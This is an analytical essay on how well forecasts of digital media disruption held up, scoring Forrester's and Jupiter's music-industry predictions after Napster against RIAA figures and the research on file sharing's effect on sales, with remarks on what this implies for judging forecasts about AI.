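# How well forecasts of digital media disruption held up, and what they imply for forecasts about AI

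## What was forecast, and how a forecast can be scored

Digital media disruption refers to what happened to music, film, books and newspapers once the internet made them cheap to copy and deliver. In the late 1990s these industries relied on physical media such as CDs, videotapes, DVDs and print. By 2020 streaming brought in 83% of US recorded-music revenue, according to the *2020 Year-End Music Industry Revenue Report* from the RIAA, the American record labels' trade body. In between, analysts, executives, futurists and government statisticians published forecasts of what the change would do, many of which gave a date and a number. Enough time has passed to check most of them. People now make similar forecasts about artificial intelligence and its effect on jobs and industries, most of which cannot be checked yet. How much the older record helps in judging the newer forecasts depends on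 scoring it fairly, which is harder than it looks.

### From Napster to streaming

In June 1999 a college student, Shawn Fanning, released Napster, a file-sharing program that let users copy music directly from one another's computers without paying the rights holders. The RIAA sued within six months. Pew Research Center's *The State of Music Online*, a history of the decade after Napster's launch, reports that nearly one in four adult internet users had downloaded music by July 2000. Lawsuits closed Napster in July 2001, but other file-sharing services took its place.

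Apple opened its iTunes store in 2003 and sold songs as paid downloads, files that the buyer pays for once and keeps. The labels would license their music only with digital rights management (DRM), software that limits how a buyer can copy or play a file. Around the start of 2009, they dropped that requirement in exchange for more freedom over prices. In 2007, Amazon released the Kindle, its e-book reader, and Netflix, which until then had posted DVDs to its customers, began to stream films over the internet. Netflix thus became a supplier of video on demand, meaning films or programmes that a viewer receives on request, by cable or internet.

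Subscription streaming, in which users pay a regular fee for access to a catalogue they do not own, spread in the 2010s. In American music, digital revenue passed physical revenue for the first time in 2011, and by 2014 download revenue had fallen two years in a row, according to RIAA data in Macmillan's *The Evolution of Digital Sound Recording Sales*. Paid streaming subscriptions doubled in 2016, according to the RIAA. So the paid download, which for some years looked like the settled future of music, was a stage that lasted about a decade. Newspapers have no comparable launch date, but their US advertising revenue peaked in 2005 and fell in most years afterwards, according to Pew Research Center's *Newspapers Fact Sheet* (2023).

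### Who made the forecasts

Market-research firms produced many of the numbers that newspapers quoted. The best documented is Forrester Research, of Cambridge, Massachusetts. *As the Dot-Com Era Fades, Forecasters Face Skepticism* (Elstein, 2001) reported that Forrester's revenue had grown more than six-fold since 1996, to $157 million, and that clients paid an average of $51,200. In 1998 and 1999, more than 200 internet-related companies cited its studies in the documents for their public share offerings. One fund manager told Elstein that this let a small company with no history forecast huge growth "but attribute what they were saying to someone else". The head of Meta Group, a rival, conceded that research firms, to some extent including his own, had made inflated forecasts. An article on online shopping from New York University's Stern School of Business described research suppliers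 rushing to outdo one another with optimistic findings to get publicity.

Even so, the firms were sometimes right. In April 2000 Forrester predicted the "imminent demise of most dot-com retailers", a forecast unlikely to please its newest customers, and Elstein lists it among the hits.

Consultancies had a related interest, because they sold advice on coping with the changes they forecast. Executives and trade associations spoke to shareholders, courts and legislators. A record label suing Napster could benefit from a large estimate of its losses, while *Piracy to hurt music firms?* (Paul, 2000) quotes an official of the American book publishers' association who called fears for his own industry "vastly overstated". Futurists sell books and talks about the long-term future. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu found that those with poor records tended to cite a few past successes to sell their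 next predictions.

Government statisticians had the least to gain from dramatic forecasts. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes ten-year employment projections that career counsellors and education planners use. It later publishes the errors in those projections, which few private firms do with their own forecasts.

Some forecasts also change the outcomes they predict. *The business of expectations* (Pollock and Williams, 2010), a study of the research firm Gartner, argues that analysts' expectations help shape markets because suppliers and customers act on them. For example, a warning about piracy may prove false because it frightened labels into licensing their music, and no scoring method can fully correct for this effect.

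### Five ways to miss

An invented case shows the method. In 2000, a consultant predicts that sales of printed maps in one country, then $400 million a year, will halve by 2005 because drivers will buy map files for their handheld computers. The consultant expects road atlases to lose the most sales and walkers' maps to hold up. Sales are actually $360 million in 2005 and don't fall to $200 million until 2012. Drivers and walkers both switch to free maps on their phones, hardly anyone pays for a file, and sales of walkers' maps collapse first.

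| Kind of error | Question | Forecast | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Up or down? | Down | Down | Right |
| Size | By how much at the due date? | $200 million | $40 million | A fifth of the forecast fall |
| Timing | How long until sales halved? | 5 years | 12 years | Timing ratio 2.4 |
| Sector | Which industry, or part of one? | Road atlases | Walkers' maps | Wrong |
| Mechanism | Through what cause? | Paid map files | Free maps on phones | Wrong |

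The timing ratio is the number of years an event took to happen divided by the number the forecast allowed, here 12 divided by 5. A ratio above 1 means the event came later than forecast, and a ratio below 1 means it came sooner. The same delay produces a larger ratio on a shorter forecast. A two-year delay gives a ratio of 3 on a one-year forecast and 1.1 on a twenty-year one, so it helps to give the years alongside the ratio. In the map case, the size error and the timing error measure the same gap in different ways. That would not be so if sales had settled permanently at $300 million, because the forecast would then never have come true.

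Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) used a similar measure in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted year, which is a timing ratio between 0.7 and 1.3. About 38% of forecasts that looked up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of those that looked further. Events were as likely to come earlier than forecast as later, so a scorer should not assume that forecasters tend to predict events too early.

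If the map market still stood above $200 million at the end of 2026, the consultant's forecast would be unresolved. It allowed five years and 26 would have passed, so its ratio would be at least 5.2. Dropping such cases makes forecasters look more accurate than they were, because it leaves out the slowest events. Counting them as false assumes that the events will never happen. Using the median of a group of forecasts avoids much of this problem. If six of nine forecasts have ratios under 2 and the other three are unresolved with minimums above 3, the median is the fifth-lowest ratio, which stays the same whatever happens to the unresolved three. An unresolved forecast that has not yet reached its date has a minimum below 1, which does not count against the forecaster.

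Scoring a forecast requires agreement on what event it predicted. For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) took forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, discarded vague phrases such as "growing role of information", removed hedges such as "if sufficient progress is made", and kept 81 statements. Ten senior Army scientists graded these from 0 to 1, with partial credit. They could skip statements outside their own field, so between four and ten of them graded each statement. A technology counted as having arrived if a prototype had passed its tests, or if it was on sale or in use in any technologically developed country. The forecasts did well by this standard.

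It is a test of feasibility, though, and almost every media forecaster would pass it, since e-readers and streaming services existed well before they earned much. Most media forecasts are about market share or money, and can be checked only against sales or usage figures. Skill at one kind of forecast may not carry over to the other. *Futurism's Track Record*, an informal survey of old predictions, gives the impression that futurists were fairly good at predicting what would become feasible, often too optimistic about dates, and weak on social consequences.

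### What a forecast has to beat

Forecasting the direction of change can be very easy. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Industry Projections Evaluation* for 2014–24, the bureau correctly projected growth or decline for 11 of 16 major sectors (69%). But 15 of the 16 grew, so predicting growth in every sector would have scored 94%.

A forecast therefore needs to be compared with a naive forecast, a simple benchmark that it should beat. For industries, BLS's *Methods of Projections Evaluation* prescribes a straight line fitted to the previous ten years of employment and extended for ten more. For total employment in 2024, the official projection missed by 6.0% and the line by 13.0%. The official projection was clearly better, but the benchmark was weak because the line was fitted to years that included the deep recession of 2008–09 and extended the decline. For construction, the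 line projected 3.5 million jobs, while the actual figure was 8.2 million. The naive method can be hard to beat in calmer conditions. When BLS checked its projections of the 2014 labour force by age group, the naive forecast was closer in most cases.

Calling a forecast accurate means little without a benchmark to compare it with. In *Evaluating the 1995 BLS projections*, Fullerton, Andreassen and Veneri (1997), who were assessing their own office's work, called the results "relatively accurate". *Evaluating BLS Projections* (2005), which covered the projections for 2000, noted that no other organisation had projected the same things, so there were no rival forecasts to compare them with. Media forecasts seldom came with a benchmark either, so a scorer has to supply one afterwards, usually a trend line that anyone could have drawn at the time.

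### Traps in the money

Suppose someone forecast in 2005 that American music revenue would one day regain its 1999 peak. Before adjusting for inflation, it did, rising from $14.6 billion in 1999 to $17.1 billion in 2023. But the 1999 figure is worth $26.9 billion in 2023 dollars, according to Radio X's *U.S. Recorded Music Revenue Up 8% in 2023* (2024), so after inflation, revenue was still more than a third lower. Whether the forecast was right depends on whether it meant nominal or inflation-adjusted dollars, and few forecasters specified which.

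The same year can also have two totals. Retail value is what listeners pay, and wholesale value is what shops and streaming services pay the labels. American music revenue in 2016 was $7.7 billion at retail and $5.3 billion at wholesale. The RIAA now reports wholesale value, and RIAA's *Paid Subscriptions Reach $6.4 Billion, 55.3% of Total US Revenue* (2026) gives $11.5 billion for 2025. That was a record, but comparing it with the retail figure of $17.1 billion for 2023 would wrongly suggest that the industry lost a third of its income in two years.

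Forecasts of "lost" revenue are even harder to score, because they depend on an estimate of what revenue would otherwise have been. An industry that earns $10 billion and expects to grow by 5% a year will expect about $12.8 billion five years later. If it then earns $11 billion, it has lost $1.8 billion against its expectations but gained $1 billion against its starting point. Forrester forecast in 2000 that labels would lose more than $3 billion by 2005, but Paul's report of the study gave no baseline.

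Estimates of losses to piracy also depend on an assumed substitution rate, the number of illegal copies that replace one sale. GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2010), a review by the US Congress's audit office, cites a survey of American students by Rob and Waldfogel in which five music downloads displaced one purchase. The common assumption that every download displaces a purchase would make the estimated loss five times as large. Estimates also depend on the price assigned to each copy. US customs officers seized 252,968 DVDs with counterfeit trademarks and valued them at $7.1 million by the manufacturers' suggested retail price, or $204,904 by domestic value. Industry associations did not always disclose their data and methods, so outsiders often could not tell which assumptions lay behind a published loss estimate.

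Digital's share of advertising revenue can rise even when digital revenue barely grows. According to Pew Research Center, digital advertising made up 17% of US newspapers' advertising revenue in 2011 and 48% in 2022, but total advertising revenue fell from $27.1 billion to $9.8 billion over the same period. Digital revenue therefore went from about $4.6 billion to about $4.7 billion. These estimates are rough because the shares come only from listed companies that report digital revenue separately. Similarly, Axios' *U.S. digital newspaper ad revenue expected to surpass print by 2026* (2022) reported a projection in which digital revenue would grow by only $251 million in four years and overtake print mainly because print revenue would shrink.

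Forecasters and statisticians sometimes count different things. Forrester put American online sales for 2000 at $44.8 billion, while the Commerce Department put them at $25.8 billion. The figures differed partly because Forrester included tickets for flights, concerts and sports events.

### Which forecasts people remember

Collections of old forecasts favor spectacular failures, which probably helps explain the general belief that technology forecasts run too high. Pew Research Center's history recalls the experts who declared record labels obsolete in 2000, long before sales had fallen seriously, but people rarely collect forecasts of a slow decline. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* accepts that forecasts usually run too high but cites mobile telephony as a success that surprised even some of its promoters. A 1999 magazine list of the "Five Worst" internet predictions,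 which Elon University keeps in its archive of old forecasts, included underestimates of the number of internet users.

Forecasters are selective too, but in favor of their successes. In a 2001 announcement carried by HispanicAd, Jupiter, another internet research firm, said that the "vast majority" of its forecasts had been on target or conservative. Admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil credit him with 86% accuracy, but Luu went through the list of predictions behind that claim and found 7%.

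One remedy is to choose forecasters without regard to whether they were right. Luu graded the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists who had made enough clear predictions, and the best got 10% right. For *The track record of futurists seems fine*, the consultancy Arb Research scored predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who are famous for their science fiction. Asimov and Clarke got about half right and Heinlein about 35%. The gap between 10% and 50% may reflect the forecasters, the difficulty of their predictions or the strictness of the graders, and no agreed scale exists to separate these.

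No complete register of media forecasts exists from which to draw a fair sample. The cases that follow are forecasts that have a known date, make a claim that later figures can check, and had some influence at the time through the press, investors or policy. Successes and failures had to meet the same criteria. Because bold forecasts spread further than dull ones, selecting for influence is likely to make these cases more extreme than the ordinary forecasts that clients paid for and filed away. The cases are therefore better evidence of how forecasts went wrong than of how often they did.

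## Record labels after Napster: the forecast of lost control

In September 2000, fifteen months after Napster's launch and while the RIAA's lawsuit against it was still in court, Forrester Research published "Content Out of Control", a report by its analyst Eric Scheirer. He argued that record labels and book publishers were losing control of their products and that none of their planned defences would work. He estimated the damage in dollars and gave 2005 as the date. He also made claims about technology, lawsuits and musicians' careers, some of which proved much more accurate than others.

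Forrester interviewed 50 music, film, book, video game and television companies. Almost three-quarters of them were already pursuing digital delivery aggressively, according to BetaNews' *Pirates Firmly In Control Of Digital Web Waters* (2000), and they expected digital sales to reach 20% of their revenue by 2003. Their executives planned to protect those sales with DRM and to sue companies and consumers who infringed their copyrights. Forrester then spoke to several dozen DRM vendors and concluded in *Music And Book Industries To Lose $4.6 Billion By 2005* that both plans would fail.

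Scheirer argued that DRM fails once a single person breaks it and puts an unprotected copy online, because the label's restricted file then competes with a free one that people can do more with. He expected lawsuits to push Napster's users towards underground services such as Gnutella and Freenet.

He called the result a "collapse of control". He expected the labels and publishers to survive but lose a good deal of money to others. By 2005, labels would lose $3.1 billion and book publishers $1.5 billion, while musicians would gain $1 billion, authors $1.3 billion, and the service companies that helped them sell online $2.8 billion. (BetaNews gave slightly different figures for publishers and service companies.) The gains total $5.1 billion and the losses $4.6 billion, so Forrester forecast a slightly larger business in which the established companies had a smaller share.

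Forrester thought film studios and game makers were much safer. Their larger files took longer to download, and an amateur could record a song or write a book far more easily than make a film. Scheirer put most weight on how people use the product. Napster appealed to people who wanted to collect songs, make their own compilations and play favourites thousands of times, and he saw no similar urge with films. He told IT World Canada for *Forrester: music, book industry to lose billions* that rental and pay-per-view already gave viewers what they wanted, which would give the studios time to adapt. The forecast depended on the studios offering video on demand within the next few years.

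### What the $3.1 billion meant

Forrester's announcement did not say what the labels' loss was measured against, and reporters interpreted it differently. Daily Variety's *Pirates will plunder music biz, report sez* (2000) treated it as a total over five years. E-Commerce Times' *No End in Sight for Net Piracy* called it a loss of "potential sales", meaning sales the labels would otherwise have made. Scheirer himself said artists and service companies would earn "a lot of the money they're making today", which sounds more like a fall from current sales.

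The E-Commerce Times version is probably right. BetaNews reported that the service companies would become a $3.3 billion industry, which is an annual figure, so the loss forecast alongside it should be annual too. On this reading, Forrester predicted that the labels' 2005 sales would be $3.1 billion lower than they would have been without piracy and defecting artists. It did not announce that baseline, so anyone scoring the forecast has to try several.

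The dollar values below come from RIAA's *Manufacturers' Unit Shipments and Retail Dollar Value*. The last column, which excludes ringtones, comes from Liebowitz (2014), *How much of the decline in sound recording sales*.

| Year | US recorded-music sales, $ billion | Change since 1999 | Change since 1999 after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 14.58 | | |
| 2000 | 14.32 | −1.8% | −5.0% |
| 2001 | 13.74 | −5.8% | −11.4% |
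| 2002 | 12.61 | −13.5% | −19.9% |
| 2003 | 11.85 | −18.7% | −26.4% |
| 2004 | 12.34 | −15.4% | −25.4% |
| 2005 | 12.27 | −15.9% | −30.7% |

In current dollars, sales were $2.3 billion lower in 2005 than in 1999, a fall three-quarters the size of Forrester's figure. Part of the gap arose because the RIAA counted ringtones, subscriptions and a few smaller items for the first time in 2005. TWICE, a trade magazine, put their combined value at $576 million. Without them, sales would have fallen by $2.9 billion. Sales of physical media alone fell by $3.4 billion.

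The fall is larger after adjusting for inflation. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf (2007), in *The Effect of File Sharing on Record Sales*, put it at 28% between 1999 and 2005, slightly less than Liebowitz's 31%. In 1999 dollars, these percentages correspond to a loss of $4.1 billion to $4.5 billion a year.

The shortfall against expected growth depends on what people expected in 2000. Stereophile's *Study Predicts $42.8 Billion Music Market by 2005* described a rival forecast in which Europe would be the slowest-growing region, with sales rising from $12.5 billion in 2000 to $14.1 billion in 2004, or about 3% a year. If American sales had grown at even that rate from 2000, they would have reached $16.6 billion in 2005, $4.3 billion more than the actual figure. Forrester's $3.1 billion would be exactly right if expected growth had been about 1.4% a year. The forecast fails badly only on Daily Variety's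 reading, because annual sales from 2001 to 2005 fell short of the 1999 level by a combined $10.1 billion, more than three times the forecast.

These are all retail figures, so the labels' own losses were smaller. Even so, the forecast was roughly the right size and much more accurate than a simple extrapolation. A straight line through the RIAA's figures for 1995 to 1999 reaches $17.6 billion in 2005, $5.4 billion too high. Subtracting the loss Forrester predicted gives $14.5 billion, which is still too high but cuts the error by more than half.

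The prediction was not a safe one in September 2000 either. US album sales rose 4% that year to a record 785.1 million, as eWeek's *Pandoras Playlist* (2001) reported, and Napster's defenders asked where the lost sales were. In *Napster Detractors Miss a Beat*, Singh, a vice president at the consultancy Bain, advised the labels to give up their obsession with piracy. He estimated that piracy would cost $4.5 billion by 2005, which was at least as close to the eventual shortfall as Forrester's figure, but he expected the cost to be tolerable. Piracy rates in developed countries had stayed around 10% for years, and the industry had kept growing through earlier changes of format, such as from cassettes to CDs. He thought the labels could gain $5 billion to $15 billion in new revenue by moving into the businesses of broadcasters, retailers and concert promoters.

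### DRM and the lawsuits

Scheirer was right that suing Napster wouldn't end file sharing. After Napster closed in 2001, its users moved to other networks, though mostly not to the ones he had named. By December 2002, according to Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf, the network used by the program KaZaA had 3.5 million people connected at once, and the second-largest, WinMX, had about 1.5 million. By 2006, about 10 million people were connected at once across all the major networks.

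The labels then sued individual users, which Scheirer had not expected. He had told Hits Daily Double in *Study Says Downloading Will Hurt Music Biz* that the public-relations backlash would cause them more trouble than they already had. The RIAA pursued more than 35,000 people over about five years, ending in 2008. The backlash came, as Pew Research Center describes, but it didn't deter the labels. Steve Sutherland, who edited the music website nme.com, had made a more accurate forecast in May 2000, when he predicted that the labels would sue individuals and that the lawsuits would backfire.

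The RIAA's lawsuits may have reduced file sharing for a time. The number of American file sharers dropped in the summer of 2003, after the RIAA announced the first suits, but it also fell every summer when students left their fast campus connections. Any effect was temporary. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf (2016) report in *The effect of file sharing on record sales, revisited* that the number of users doubled between January 2004 and January 2006. When Pew surveyed online adults around the end of the lawsuit campaign, 15% admitted to downloading or sharing files this way.

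DRM did no better. Singh had accepted that skilled hackers would break any code, but he thought the average consumer had neither the motivation nor the skill to do the same. But as Scheirer pointed out, the average consumer only had to search for a file that somebody else had unlocked. One copy-protection scheme for CDs could be defeated with a felt-tip pen. By the time the labels let Apple drop DRM from iTunes, unprotected copies of almost everything had been free online for years.

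Scheirer went further, though, and said that business models depending on the control of content would never "reap sustainable revenues". He was wrong, because subscription streaming depends on control, since subscribers lose access to the music when they stop paying, and streaming now earns the labels most of their money. He was right that listeners wanted "to access music as a service", as he told IT World Canada. He also expected them to pay for it, and BetaNews listed subscriptions among the offerings he foresaw. But he thought this market would develop without the long-established companies, whereas streaming services now pay the labels for much of their music.

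### The money that was to go to artists

The predicted transfer of money to musicians was the weakest part of the forecast. Scheirer told Paul that selling directly to fans was a small trend in 2000 but would be "a very major trend within about two years". According to Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf's paper, the five biggest record companies still had 83.6% of American CD sales in 2002, and 97% of the albums on that year's genre charts came from labels associated with the RIAA.

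The experiments that Pew collected mostly came later and from musicians who were already well known. Wilco put an album online for free after its label dropped the band in 2001. The album sold more than 500,000 copies, but only after a label released it on CD. Radiohead let fans choose their own price for an album in 2007, and Nine Inch Nails took $1.6 million in just over a week in 2008, both after the date Forrester had forecast.

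Forrester's $1 billion forecast for independent musicians can't be checked exactly, because the RIAA's figures don't separate out what they earned online. Its $2.8 billion forecast for service companies can be roughly compared with the size of the market. In 2005 Americans spent about $1.1 billion on music downloads, ringtones and subscriptions, and much of that went to the labels. Forrester's figure also covered services for authors and income from advertising and merchandise, but it is hard to see how the service companies could have come close. The executives Forrester interviewed were even further off, expecting a fifth of their revenue to be digital by 2003. The RIAA recorded no digital music sales in the US until 2004, when they made up 1.5% of total music sales.

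Allan Adler, of the American publishers' trade association, gave a reason to doubt the transfer when Paul reported the forecast. The novelist Stephen King was then selling a serial from his own website, and Adler calculated that King had roughly broken even. If King could do no better, a new author with no audience had little reason to leave a publisher, which promoted books as well as printing them. The same reasoning applied to musicians. Online distribution made it cheap to deliver a song but did little to help an unknown band get noticed, and the labels still controlled much of the money and contacts needed for that.

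### Did file sharing cause the fall?

Forrester predicted the size of the fall well. It is harder to tell whether it was right about the reason, which economists have debated for two decades. Comparing albums' downloads with their sales doesn't help much, because popular albums are both bought and copied a lot. Comparing people who download with people who don't has a similar problem, because those with more time than money would buy fewer CDs anyway.

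Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf tried to get around this with logs from two file-sharing servers, which recorded 1.75 million downloads over the last 17 weeks of 2002. They matched the American downloads to weekly sales of 680 albums. They needed something that would change how much Americans downloaded without changing how much they wanted to buy, and chose German school holidays. Many of the files Americans copied came from Germany, and when German students were at home, more of their files were available and downloads finished faster.

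Felix Oberholzer-Gee and Koleman Strumpf found that file sharing had no statistically detectable effect on sales. Even their least precise estimates ruled out a loss of more than 24.1 million albums in 2002, or 3% of sales, in a year when CD sales fell by about 80 million. They suggested other causes for the decline. Spending on DVDs and videotapes rose by more than $5 billion between 1999 and 2003, about twice the fall in album sales, and spending on video games rose by $3 billion. Households without a computer, which presumably weren't sharing files, reported spending 43% less on CDs in 2004 than in 1999. This household comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because households still without a computer in 2004 were probably poorer as a group than those without one in 1999.

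Stan Liebowitz, an economist at the University of Texas at Dallas, attacked the study in *Why the Oberholzer-Gee/Strumpf Article on File Sharing Is Not Credible* (2016). He calculated that German school holidays affected less than 0.2% of the files available to Americans, far too few to have a measurable effect. He pointed out that the paper's figures implied that 79% of German students were on holiday in an average week, about four times the true share. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf replied that he had undercounted German file sharers by leaving out students over 17 and under 12. They added that including too many students in the holiday variable would not bias their results.

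Liebowitz (2017), in *Responding to Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf's Attempted Defense of Their Piracy Paper*, then reported a more basic mistake. Using the published German school calendar, he found that the holiday data began a week earlier than the download data, so the study compared each week's American downloads with the previous week's German holidays. If so, the main results are unreliable, because the theory requires the files to be available when the downloading happens. Liebowitz published his figures, but the full data behind the original paper have never been public. The original paper also had evidence that didn't depend on German students. For example, summer's share of annual album sales stayed at about 37% after file sharing spread, even though fewer people shared files in summer. Liebowitz disputes this evidence too, but the holiday problem doesn't affect it.

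Most other studies found that file sharing did reduce sales, but they disagree about how much. Some of the disagreement comes only from confusing a percentage of sales with a percentage of the decline in sales. If a study found that file sharing cut sales by 20% in 2002, when American sales were about 20% below their 1999 level after inflation, file sharing would account for the entire decline. A reader who took the figure to mean 20% of the decline would wrongly attribute the other 80% to other causes. In a 2014 review, Liebowitz accuses Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf of making this mistake in their own survey of the evidence, where they concluded that piracy explained at most about a fifth of the decline.

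Liebowitz converted the results of 12 studies into the estimated share of the decline in record sales that was due to file sharing. Counting a study with two results as half, 7.5 of the 12 found that file sharing caused the whole decline, and the others averaged about 50%. Share of the decline is the right unit, but his average shouldn't be taken at face value. The 12 were the studies that had found some harm, and he covered the studies that found no harm in a separate discussion. Five of the 12 were by Liebowitz himself or another economist, Alejandro Zentner. Many also used internet access as a stand-in for file sharing, which risks attributing to piracy the sales lost to other online activities. Liebowitz (2005), for instance, compared record sales and internet use across 99 American cities.

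Work by the economist Seung-Hyun Hong suggests that the estimates of 100% are too high. According to Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf's 2016 article, Hong at first found that file sharing explained the entire decline, but the estimate fell to 20% once Hong accounted for differences between early and later internet users. Liebowitz argues that 40% is the better reading of the same results.

The two sides also disagree about the baseline, meaning what would have happened without Napster. Liebowitz concluded in 2005 that file sharing had caused the whole fall and also prevented fairly strong growth. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf think the growth of the 1990s was the exception. After inflation, American music revenue rose by about 75% in that decade, having barely grown over the previous twenty years. This was partly because people were buying CDs of music they already owned on vinyl or cassette, which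 was bound to end. Revenue had also fallen by 35% between 1978 and 1983, when disco collapsed, without any file sharing. If the CD boom was ending anyway, Forrester's $3.1 billion included money the labels would have lost even without Napster.

File sharing probably caused a substantial part of the fall in music sales up to 2005, and perhaps most of it, but the evidence doesn't support a precise share. Scheirer had forecast that labels would lose money through copying and the departure of artists. Very few artists left, yet the fall was about as large as he forecast, so either copying did more damage than he expected or something he left out, such as competition from DVDs, made up the difference. Forrester soon changed its explanation. Its *Downloads Did Not Cause The Music Slump, But They Can Cure It*, which drew on a 2002 survey of 1,000 online consumers, concluded that piracy was not responsible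 for the drop in sales. According to Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf, another Forrester study had found by 2004 that piracy was displacing sales.

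## Paid downloads and subscriptions: forecasts of a recovery

Jupiter and Forrester, which forecast the labels' losses, also forecast how the labels would recover the money. Between 1998 and 2006, they published forecasts of what Americans, and later Europeans, would spend on legal digital music. These were usually more accurate about digital music's share of sales than about total sales, which kept falling for years though the firms had expected them to recover. Sales recovered in the 2010s through subscriptions. Jupiter had expected subscriptions to lead digital sales by the end of 2003, while Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, had dismissed them.

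### What Jupiter and Forrester forecast

In July 1998, a year before Napster, Jupiter forecast that Americans would spend $30 million on music delivered as files in 2002. Nicholls (1998), in *Jupiter Projects Only $30 Million in Digital Music Distribution*, reported that this would be 2.2% of the $1.4 billion they would spend on music online, with most of the rest going to CDs ordered from websites. Jupiter still urged the labels to start selling files. Its analyst Mark Mooradian warned that the longer they waited, the more ground they would lose to pirated copies and independent labels.

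Three years later Jupiter was far more optimistic. In July 2001 it forecast that online music sales, again including CDs ordered online, would reach $6.2 billion in 2006. According to ClickZ's *Stop the Music*, it then cut the figure to $5.5 billion because of the weak economy, falling spending on music and the late launch of online subscription services. Only $1.6 billion of the $5.5 billion would come from digital music. Subscriptions would bring in $1.0 billion, down from $1.2 billion in the July forecast.

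Forrester's 2002 report on the slump forecast that digital music sales would reach $2.1 billion by 2007, or 17% of the American market. Sales were about $3 million in 2001, according to the Irish Times' *Looking forward to a $2 billion digital music market*. In 2003, Forrester's *CDs And DVDs To Go The Way Of The LP* forecast that downloads would make up 33% of music sales within five years, that online revenue would lift total sales by more than half a billion dollars in 2004, and that the industry's decline would end.

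Forrester's 2006 report *Legal Music Downloads In Europe Will Hit Nearly €4 Billion In 2011* forecast that downloads would grow from 3% of European music sales in 2006 to 36% in 2011. Physical sales would fall from €9.1 billion to €7 billion, but downloads would more than make up for the loss and raise total sales to nearly €11 billion.

The American outcomes below come from the RIAA's yearly tables, with some later revisions that the U.S. Census Bureau's *Motion Picture and Sound Recording Industries* (2011) reprinted.

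| Forecast | Due | Figure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter, 1998 | 2002 | $30 million of digital delivery | Probably under $10 million |
| Jupiter, revised | 2006 | $1.0 billion from subscriptions | $0.2 billion |
| Jupiter, revised | 2006 | $0.6 billion from paid downloads | $0.9 billion |
| Forrester, 2002 | 2007 | $2.1 billion of digital sales, 17% of the market | $1.5 billion, 14%; with phone sales and radio royalties, $2.4 billion, 23% |
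| Forrester, 2003 | 2004 | Total sales up by over $0.5 billion | Up $0.49 billion |
| Forrester, 2003 | 2008 | 33% of sales from downloads | Downloads 20%; all digital 34% |
| Forrester, 2006 (Europe) | 2011 | Total sales up to nearly €11 billion | Sales fell 6% in 2008 alone |

The RIAA's tables don't list CDs ordered online separately, so they can't be used to check Jupiter's $5.5 billion forecast. But Jupiter said this would be nearly a third of all American music sales, which implies a total of more than $16.5 billion. Actual sales in 2006 were $11.8 billion.

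### A larger share of a smaller market

Jupiter's 1998 forecast was too high, although the figure looks low. Even in late 2003, subscription services had only about 50,000 customers between them, Jobs told Goodell in the Rolling Stone interview *Steve Jobs*. At $10 a month each, those customers would have paid $6 million a year. iTunes had by then sold 20 million songs at about a dollar each, so digital sales must have passed $30 million in 2003 or 2004. The timing ratio is 1.25 or 1.5, depending on the year, which is a small miss for a forecast made before a real market existed.

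Forrester's 2002 forecast did better. It predicted a 700-fold increase in six years, and even the strictest count for 2007, which includes only downloads and subscriptions, reached 70% of its figure. The higher count also includes $0.9 billion of sales to phones. Forrester had expected people to download songs to their phones, but they mostly bought ringtones. According to the RIAA, full-length songs and videos made up only 16% of the phone market by 2008, and music sales to phones fell 28% in 2010, to $527 million. A naive forecast in 2002 would have put digital music sales near zero, since the RIAA had not yet recorded any.

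Forrester was also right about what listeners wanted. It said that a paid service had to offer music from every label, let buyers burn songs to CD or copy them to a player, and sell by the song or album. It expected the labels to agree to this by 2005. Apple opened iTunes in April 2003 with more than 200,000 songs from all five big record companies, and buyers could burn them to as many CDs as they liked (Apple 2003). Forrester had allowed three years for this and it took about one, a timing ratio of roughly 0.3. Sales then took longer to build. Download revenue nearly tripled to $504 million in 2005, the year Forrester had said downloading would start to soar.

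The 2003 forecast of a 33% share is harder to score. If "downloads" meant all digital music, the forecast was almost exact. The RIAA first put digital's share in 2008 at 32%, and Friedlander's *News and Notes On 2009 RIAA Shipment Data* later revised it to 34%. Paid downloads alone made up a fifth of sales that year. They had reached 26% by 2009 and didn't pass a third until 2010 at the earliest, which gives a timing ratio of at least 1.4.

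The forecast of the broad share was also right partly because the market shrank. American music sales fell from $11.9 billion in 2003 to $8.8 billion in 2008. Digital revenue of about $3.0 billion was 34% of 2008 sales, but it would have been 25% if total sales had held steady, as Forrester expected. A forecast that gives only a share can therefore be right because of a decline in total sales that the forecaster did not foresee.

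The forecast for 2004 has a similar flaw. Total sales rose by $491 million, very close to Forrester's "more than half a billion", but $300 million of the rise came from physical media, according to the RIAA. CDs gained $214 million and music videos, mostly on DVD, gained $207 million, while older formats shrank. Digital music contributed $190 million, which overstates its growth because the RIAA did not count digital sales in 2003. Forrester was right about the direction and size of the change but mostly wrong about its cause. Sales slipped again in 2005 and then fell much faster, by 12% in 2007 and about 15% in 2008.

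The slide took eight years to end, when Forrester had forecast about one. Friedlander's *News and Notes on 2015 RIAA Shipment and Revenue Statistics* reports that 2015 was the fifth year in a row in which the American market grew at wholesale value, so the growth began in 2011. In retail dollars, the 2014 total of $7.0 billion was less than half the 1999 peak.

Europe fared no better. Forrester's total required growth of about 3% a year from 2006, but International Business Times' *Global music sales down 8 percent in 2008* reported that European sales fell 6% in 2008. The download forecast was also ambitious. It required European downloads alone to exceed, by 2011, the value of all digital music sales worldwide in 2007, which IFPI, the record industry's international trade body, put at about $2.9 billion.

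### Fourteen years to the first billion

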